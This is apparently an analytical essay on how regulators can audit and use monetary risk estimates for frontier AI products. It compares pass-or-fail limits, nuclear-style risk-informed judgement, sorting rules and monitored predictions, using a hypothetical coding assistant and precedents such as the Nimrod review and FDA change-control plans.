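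Financial regulators often treat an auditor's independence as doubtful if one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. An auditor whose clients all pay the same amount would need at least ten clients to stay within the 10% limit, or seven to stay within the 15% limit. Most specialists in frontier AI could not find that many, so they would need either a higher limit or other work. Other work can also create conflicts of interest, especially advising the companies they audit.

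*Frontier AI Auditing* lists several alternative sources of funding, including insurers, business customers, a regulator-run pool and an industry levy. It does not yet recommend any of them, but calls for progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026.

Insurers have a direct interest in accurate estimates because they lose money if they underestimate a risk, but only up to the maximum the policy pays. An insurer that covers up to $100 million loses the same amount whether an attack costs $100 million or $10 billion, so it has little reason to pay for an audit of the most extreme risks. Insurers also have no direct interest in harms for which nobody can successfully sue the developer.

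A levy would avoid this problem and could be very small. If the leading developers had a combined revenue of $100 billion a year, a levy of 0.02% would raise $20 million, enough to employ 40 specialists at $500,000 each. Deciding who spends the money is harder, because if the industry's association chose the auditors, the companies would still be choosing them together.

The best evidence for changing who pays auditors comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Normally, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and the auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other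 people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

Ghanem and Al-Bander had to assume how much an auditor's reports depend on who pays the auditor, while the Gujarat experiment measured a similar effect. Jackson and colleagues list the random assignment of evaluators among their research priorities. Part of the Gujarat scheme would work well for AI, because a second team can repeat a test of a misuse filter just as it can measure a chimney's emissions again. The second team cannot check a forecast of next year's cybercrime by repeating a measurement, so it would have to build its own risk model. The ammonia exercise suggests that honest teams could still reach widely different estimates.

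## Four ways a risk estimate can enter a formal decision

Competent teams can produce very different estimates for the same product. How much this matters depends on how the decision-maker uses the estimate. A regulator can compare it with a pass-or-fail limit, weigh it with other evidence in a reasoned judgement, use it to decide how closely to review the product, or treat it as a prediction and reopen the approval if it proves wrong.

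The file on the hypothetical coding assistant leads to a different result under each use. Its main figures are an estimate of $96 million a year (range $32 million to $288 million), a baseline of $40 million without AI, and an estimate of $54 million with safeguards. The table applies one invented rule of each type.

| Use | What the assessor attests | Result for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Pass-or-fail limit | The estimate is sound, and its whole range is below $100 million | Refused |
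| Argued judgement | The evidence as a whole supports release | Approved with conditions |
| Sorting rule | The product is in the right review category | Sent to the deepest review, with no decision yet on release |
| Monitored prediction | The forecast is specific enough to check, and somebody will check it | Approved for a year, unless misuse exceeds the forecast |

### A pass-or-fail limit

The regulator first publishes a limit, its unit and a decision rule. The developer then submits an estimate, and the assessor checks it and compares it with the limit. Nothing else about the product can change the result. The assessor therefore has to make a strong claim about a forecast that can at best be found plausible. The assessor can judge whether it is plausible only if the developer discloses its whole risk model, including the source and range of every input and the attacks it left out.

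In the example, the safeguards reduce the estimate to $54 million. But if the attackers' success rate with AI is 9%, the top of its range, the losses are still $102 million, and the assessor has to refuse. At 8.7%, the losses would be just under $100 million, and the assistant would pass. The release therefore depends on whether the rate is 8.7% or 9%, which no expert on cybercrime can tell.

A developer can take advantage of this without lying. If it lowers each of the four inputs behind the $96 million by 10%, the estimate falls to $63 million, and each new input looks as reasonable as the old one. It could also split the assistant into two products with half the losses each. A guard band protects against honest errors, but a developer that knows the band's width can lower its estimate enough to fall below the band. Regulators could make such adjustments harder by setting the inputs that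 all developers share, such as the number of criminal groups and the average loss per attack.

The choice of unit can matter even more than the estimate. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, a technical report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that it is unclear where to draw the line for AI-enabled cybercrime and mentions a 10% increase as one candidate. Murray and colleagues cite an estimate of hundreds of billions of dollars a year for all cybercrime. If the total is $500 billion, the assistant's extra $56 million is an increase of about 0.01%, and almost 900 such products could enter the market before the total rose by 10%. Compared with the $40 million baseline for the attacks in the model, the same $56 million is a 140% increase, and better data on attackers would not move either percentage across the 10% line.

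A limit on all harm also has to be adjusted for a model that covers only some of that harm. Murray and colleagues suggest working out how a scenario relates to the broader category it represents, scaling the limit to match, and then determining how strong the safeguards must be. If the modelled attacks make up a fifth of the crimes the assistant could help commit, a general limit of $100 million becomes $20 million for those attacks. That one-fifth share is itself an estimate, and probably one of the weakest in the file.

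### One piece of evidence in an argued judgement

American nuclear regulators have the most developed version of this approach. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) first published its Regulatory Guide 1.174 in 1998. It applies when the operator of a plant wants to change something that its licence depends on, such as how often it tests a pump. The operator describes the change, analyses its effects, plans how to monitor them and submits the case to the NRC. The staff then judge the change against five principles:

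1. It complies with the current regulations, unless the operator is also asking for an exemption.
2. It is consistent with defence in depth, which means having several layers of protection so that safety does not depend on any single one.
3. It keeps sufficient safety margins.
4. Any increase in risk is small and consistent with the NRC's safety goals.
5. The operator monitors the effects of the change.

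Only the fourth principle relies on a risk estimate. For damage to the reactor core, the guide divides possible increases into three regions.

| Increase in core-damage frequency per reactor-year | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|
| More than 1 in 100,000 | It does not normally consider the change |
| Between 1 in 1 million and 1 in 100,000 | It considers the change if the operator can reasonably show that the plant's total frequency is below 1 in 10,000 |
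| Less than 1 in 1 million | It considers the change even without a calculated total, unless there are signs that the total is considerably above 1 in 10,000 |

Suppose a plant has a core-damage frequency of 1 in 50,000 a year, and a change would add 1 in 500,000. The increase is in the middle region and the total is low enough, so the NRC will consider the request. It may still refuse if the change removes the only backup for an important pump, because a small calculated increase does not make up for a lost layer of protection. The boundaries between the regions are not sharp, and the staff look more closely at a request the nearer it is to a boundary. The NRC calls this approach "risk-informed" rather than "risk-based" because it never bases a decision on the number alone.

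Two features of the guide would be useful for AI. An operator needs less evidence when the increase in risk is very small, so the effort goes where an error would matter most. Operators also have to track the combined effect of successive changes. An AI regulator with a similar rule could stop a developer from adding 10% to the risk with each new model and calling every increase insignificant.

An equivalent rule for the coding assistant might be that the assessor normally rejects an added loss of more than $100 million a year, but considers one between $10 million and $100 million if AI products together add less than $1 billion. The assistant adds $56 million without its safeguards and $14 million with them, so it falls in the middle range either way, and the decision depends on the rest of the file. If a single filter is the only protection against misuse, the assistant fails the test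 of defence in depth. The assessor might approve it on condition that the developer also verifies the identity of customers who ask for help breaking into networks, and reports any misuse it finds.

### Safety cases and the Nimrod

Outside nuclear power, such a judgement usually takes the form of a safety case. The developer states a main claim, for instance that releasing the assistant will add less than $100 million a year to losses from cybercrime. It divides this into smaller claims: that the list of attacks is complete, that the inputs are sound, and that the safeguards stop three in four attackers. Each needs its own evidence. The assessor examines the evidence and checks whether the main claim follows from the smaller ones.

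Touzet and colleagues would use the results of a risk model as evidence in a safety case. The $96 million would then support one of the case's smaller claims. They stress that the safety case does not replace the risk model, because it does not aim to cover every scenario or to estimate how likely and severe the harm is.

An argument that depends on many claims can easily fail. As calculated earlier, 95% confidence in each of ten independent claims gives only about 60% confidence in the whole argument. If the argument fails, the assistant may still be safe, but the developer will not have shown it. A second argument can help. If two arguments each have a 60% chance of holding and share no assumptions, there is an 84% chance that at least one holds. If both depend on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, that chance falls to 75%, and adding more arguments that depend on the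 same assumption could never raise it above 80%. An assessor should therefore look for shared assumptions before counting arguments.

A safety case can become paperwork, as happened with the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft. In September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had produced a safety case for the fleet, which the Ministry of Defence had accepted the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009) concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the danger. The people involved had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and treated the safety case as a way to document that belief. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". Haddon-Cave recommended making safety cases shorter and renaming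 them "risk cases", so that the people writing them would look for dangers instead of arguing that there were none.

AI developers could repeat this mistake, because a company usually starts writing the case when it already wants to release the model. It can select favourable evidence and bury an unresolved problem deep in a long document. The developer therefore has to disclose the evidence against the main claim and list every open question. The assessor should try to refute the case and give written reasons for the decision, because otherwise almost any result could be defended as "judgement".

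### A sorting rule

An estimate can also determine how much scrutiny a product gets. The regulator defines bands of risk and a type of review for each, the developer submits a rough estimate, and the assessor checks that the product is in the right band. The review is then the basis for the release decision. Software assurance levels in aviation work similarly, except that they depend only on the severity of a failure.

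Halstead and Righetti conclude from their worm estimates that damage of billions of dollars a year gives AI companies a prima facie reason to test for the relevant capability. This conclusion can hold despite a large error in the estimates. If the true figure were a tenth of $2.4 billion, it would still be $240 million a year, which is more than enough to justify the tests.

Cruder measures can serve as an initial filter. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends using the amount of computation in a model's training this way. Training computation is a poor indicator of risk, but developers can measure it easily and forecast it early. The AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations is a filter of this kind.

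Suppose the regulator checks only the documents for products with expected losses below $10 million a year, has outside evaluators test those between $10 million and $100 million, and commissions two independent risk models for those above $100 million. The assistant's $96 million is in the middle band. But nobody has yet checked its safeguards or the inputs to the estimate, so a careful regulator would use the top of the range, $288 million, and commission the two models. At the price SaferAI paid for expert estimates, two models of one scenario would cost about $20,000 and take eight weeks. If the $288 million turns out to be far too high, the developer will have lost some time and money but will still have its product.

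Putting a dangerous product in the lowest band is a more serious error than rating a safe one too high, because products in that band get hardly any further attention. A developer can get a dangerous product into the lowest band by describing it narrowly or by modelling only small crimes. The developer should therefore have to disclose its capability tests and any fact that would move the product to a higher band. The regulator can also give a random sample of low-band products the full review. If it samples 5% of them, a developer that has understated the risk of ten products has a 40% chance of being caught at least once.

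### A prediction to monitor after approval

The developer can instead make a forecast that can be checked against later events. Before release, the developer writes down what it expects to observe, how it will measure this and what result would reopen the assessment. The assessor attests that the forecast is specific, the measurements are adequate and somebody will carry them out. The developer must then disclose the results as they arrive, along with any change to the product.

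American medical device law has a related arrangement for changes a manufacturer plans in advance. In 2022 Congress allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. According to the FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices, the plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan.

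For example, a plan for software that finds tumours on lung scans might allow retraining on images from new scanners if the software still finds at least 90% of tumours. Under this plan, the manufacturer may not release a retrained version that finds 88%. To make the software detect heart disease as well, the manufacturer needs to submit a new application. A manufacturer could exploit such a plan by describing the permitted changes so broadly that almost anything qualifies, so the FDA has to examine the plan's limits as carefully as the first version of the device.

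Similarly, the AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not foresee in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after its release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count as substantial modifications.

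Both rules respond to changes in the product. But a forecast can also fail when the product stays the same, for instance if criminals find a new use for it. The AI Act requires providers to monitor their systems and correct any that no longer comply, but a failed forecast does not by itself require a new conformity assessment. A regulator who wanted it to would have to write that into the conditions of approval. Murray and colleagues describe a suitable trigger, saying that somebody should review a risk model's inputs if it predicts a tenfold rise in damage and real losses hardly move. The same review is more urgent when the forecast was too low.

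Total losses are hard to monitor for the coding assistant, because victims rarely know which tools an attacker used. The developer can instead forecast how many attackers its investigators will identify each year. It expects 50 attackers to get past the safeguards, and if investigators normally identify half of them, they should find about 25. The regulator could reopen the assessment if they find 35 or more. Provided the cases are independent, a correct forecast has about a 3% chance of triggering a review. If 100 attackers get past the safeguards, the chance is about 99%.

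The developer could defeat this test by looking less carefully. If 100 attackers get through but its investigators now identify only a quarter of them, they find 25, as forecast. An outside evaluator could detect this by opening some accounts and behaving like an attacker. If the investigators catch 5 of 20 such accounts, they are identifying about a quarter of attackers, not half.

*CENTRY* (2026) proposes a more continuous form of monitoring. Its framework sets a "risk budget" with acceptable limits for the parts of an AI system, and repeatedly updates ratings for the data, hardware and models based on how the system interacts with its surroundings. These ratings could help a developer identify which part has changed, but they do not measure amounts of harm, so a regulator would still need a risk model to convert a worse rating into dollars or injuries.

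Monitoring is least suitable for catastrophes, because reopening an assessment after a billion-dollar attack can only help prevent later ones. For these risks, a regulator needs early warnings, such as a new capability or a rise in failed attacks, and the power to stop sales while it investigates.

### Should a threshold decide, or only inform?

Researchers disagree about how much weight a limit on risk should have in decisions about AI. Koessler and colleagues want it to inform decisions without determining them. Their argument has three main premises:

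1. Harm is what matters, and a capability is only an indication of it. A limit on harm is therefore the more principled starting point.
2. Estimates of harm from AI are still very unreliable, while capabilities are easier to test.
3. A strict limit on estimated risk may encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates.

They conclude that companies should define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds for now. For example, a developer might start with a limit of $100 million a year, calculate that a model able to solve 25 of 40 hacking tasks would exceed it, and apply stronger safeguards to any model that solves 25 or more. If estimates become more reliable, risk thresholds can play a more direct role.

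The main objection is that the developer still needs the unreliable estimate to get from $100 million to 25 tasks. If the estimate is wrong by a factor of three, the capability threshold is wrong too, but it looks like a precise test result. The approach still has the advantage that the developer does the translation in advance, when outsiders can examine it, rather than in the week before a release. Another objection is that if a threshold merely "informs" a decision, a company can ignore it when it is inconvenient. Koessler and colleagues value thresholds partly because they discourage motivated reasoning about how much risk is acceptable. To keep that benefit, a company that departs from its threshold should have to explain why in writing.

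SaferAI would give explicit limits a larger role. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* argues that limits expressed in words are open to interpretation and easy for a company to revise. It adds that nobody can judge whether safeguards are sufficient without estimating the harm that remains. The argument also draws on the history of nuclear power. Until 1966, the case for reactor safety rested on the claim that physical barriers would contain any accident. When experts recognised that a meltdown in a large reactor could breach these barriers, regulators had to argue that such accidents were improbable, which required estimates of their probability. The first estimates were poor but led to better ones. This reasoning supports the division of labour that Touzet and colleagues describe, in which regulators compare audited estimates with fixed limits.

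The history of nuclear regulation supports SaferAI's case for building risk models now, but it is weaker support for letting their estimates determine decisions. The NRC published Regulatory Guide 1.174 about 23 years after the Reactor Safety Study, and even then the estimate was relevant to only one of the guide's five principles. SaferAI's own researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers in their cyber models. They could reply that a regulator can set a limit today and enforce it strictly only when the estimates are good enough. That seems reasonable, and it would give developers a clear reason to improve the estimates, provided the regulator also sets a date for deciding whether they have.

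A more fundamental criticism comes from Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. Their argument concerns AI in weapons, defence and critical infrastructure, and runs roughly as follows:

1. How much risk is acceptable is a question for society. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis, held that in a democracy the technologist's role ends with quantifying the risk.
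2. Safety-critical and defence systems already have risk thresholds, largely the result of democratic deliberation, and AI should not be exempt from them.
3. AI companies and organisations concerned with AI safety are setting their own thresholds and changing the meaning of established terms such as "safety case".

They conclude that companies are weakening the standards that protect the public. They also reject average human performance as a benchmark for these systems, because AI fails differently and less predictably than people do.

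Starr's division of labour can be hard to apply because the unit of an estimate may already contain a value judgement. According to Starr, people who judge risk from the individual's point of view consider one person disabled for a year worse than 365 people disabled for a day each. Similarly, an estimate of $96 million in losses could mean that 48 companies lose $2 million each or that 960,000 people lose $100 each. If technologists are only to quantify risk, they have to report who suffers the losses and let others weigh them.

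The argument is strong for an AI system that controls an aircraft or a power plant, where replacing a tested limit with a company's own would clearly be worse. It is less useful for the coding assistant, because no legislature has decided how much cybercrime a software tool may contribute to, and limits on equipment failures do not easily apply to deliberate misuse. Until somebody sets a limit, developers will keep releasing products by their own standards, whether or not they publish them.

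The three positions are closer on who should decide. Koessler and colleagues call regulators the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds, and Touzet and colleagues leave the acceptable level of risk to policymakers. They still differ with Khlaaf and Myers West on whether temporary company thresholds do harm in the meantime by becoming precedents. Ziosi and colleagues give this worry some support, finding that new safety practices for frontier AI are often out of line with established risk management and may undermine it. An expiry date on every company-set threshold would help, because a regulator would then have to replace the threshold, renew it openly or let it lapse.

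### What a reviewable estimate has to contain

All four uses need an estimate that an outsider can examine part by part. The table lists the fields such an estimate would need, using the coding assistant as the example.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision, limit and decision rule, with their date and author | Release in Europe; $100 million a year, set by the regulator before the estimate |
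| Product version and conditions of access | Version 3, through the developer's website only |
| Type of harm, unit, period and victims | Dollars lost by companies in a year |
| Exposure, with a definition of what counts as one case | 1,600 attempts, each an actual attempt to break into a network |
| Scenarios included and left out | Attacks on companies, but not on private individuals |
| Baseline without the product | $40 million |
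| Value, range and source of every input | Success rate of 3%, from 1% to 9%, from named experts |
| Assumptions about inputs that may rise together | Number of attackers independent of their success rate |
| Result, with the type of average and the meaning of the range | $96 million, a product of best guesses |
| Effect of the safeguards | $54 million if they stop three in four attackers |
| At least one severe scenario | One attacker sells a way around the filter |
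| Forecasts to monitor and results that reopen the assessment | 25 identified attackers; review at 35 |
| Unresolved objections and conflicts of interest | One expert considers the success rate far too low |

*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems by their consequences, separates five quantities that are easy to confuse when describing exposure. For the recruitment software, the total exposure is the 20,000 applications from qualified people. The AI-influenced exposure is the applications among these where the software's output affected the decision. The affected decisions are the 1,200 wrongful rejections, and the harmed decisions might be the 300 of these applicants who would otherwise have got an interview. The incremental loss is the difference between the software's result and that of a stated alternative. If the alternative is human recruiters, who wrongly rejected 1,400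 people, the software's incremental loss is minus 200. A developer that reports only the incremental loss is reporting accurately but omitting the software's 1,200 wrongful rejections.

The definition of a single case can change an estimate by several orders of magnitude. Murray and colleagues found a figure of 493 million ransomware attempts worldwide in 2022. With about 3,000 criminals, that would be more than 160,000 attempts per person a year, so the figure probably includes every scan or phishing email. Murray and colleagues instead count only attempts to exploit a weakness in a particular device, and assume that a group of ten makes 200 a year. Applying the success rate for these narrower attempts to the 493 million would give far too many successful attacks.

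Separately from the expected loss, *R-BED* calls for a plausible severe scenario, with its assumptions but without a probability, to test whether the system and the organisation could withstand it. If the scenario is missing, the claim that they could withstand one remains unresolved, however low the expected loss. Suppose one attacker finds a wording that defeats the assistant's filter and sells it to 2,000 others. With the same inputs as before, they would cause $960 million in losses over a year. If the developer could detect and stop this within a week, the losses would be about $18 million, so the assessor should ask for evidence of how quickly the developer can react.

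Murray and colleagues' estimate of the number of criminal groups is an example of a traceable input. They start with about 700 affiliates, the criminals who carry out attacks with ransomware that others supply. They assume that roughly a third of these, or 200, are groups of about ten people, and that 40% of the groups attack companies of the relevant size, which leaves 80. About 40% of those both encrypt and steal data, which leaves 32. Of attacks, 29% begin with a weakness in a public-facing system, which gives about ten groups.

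To calculate the ends of the range, 1 and 40 groups, they use 32% in the last step instead of 29%. The error has little effect, since using 29% would lower the upper end from 39 groups to 36 before rounding. A reader can find the error in a few minutes and work out its effect, but couldn't do so if the file contained only the number ten.
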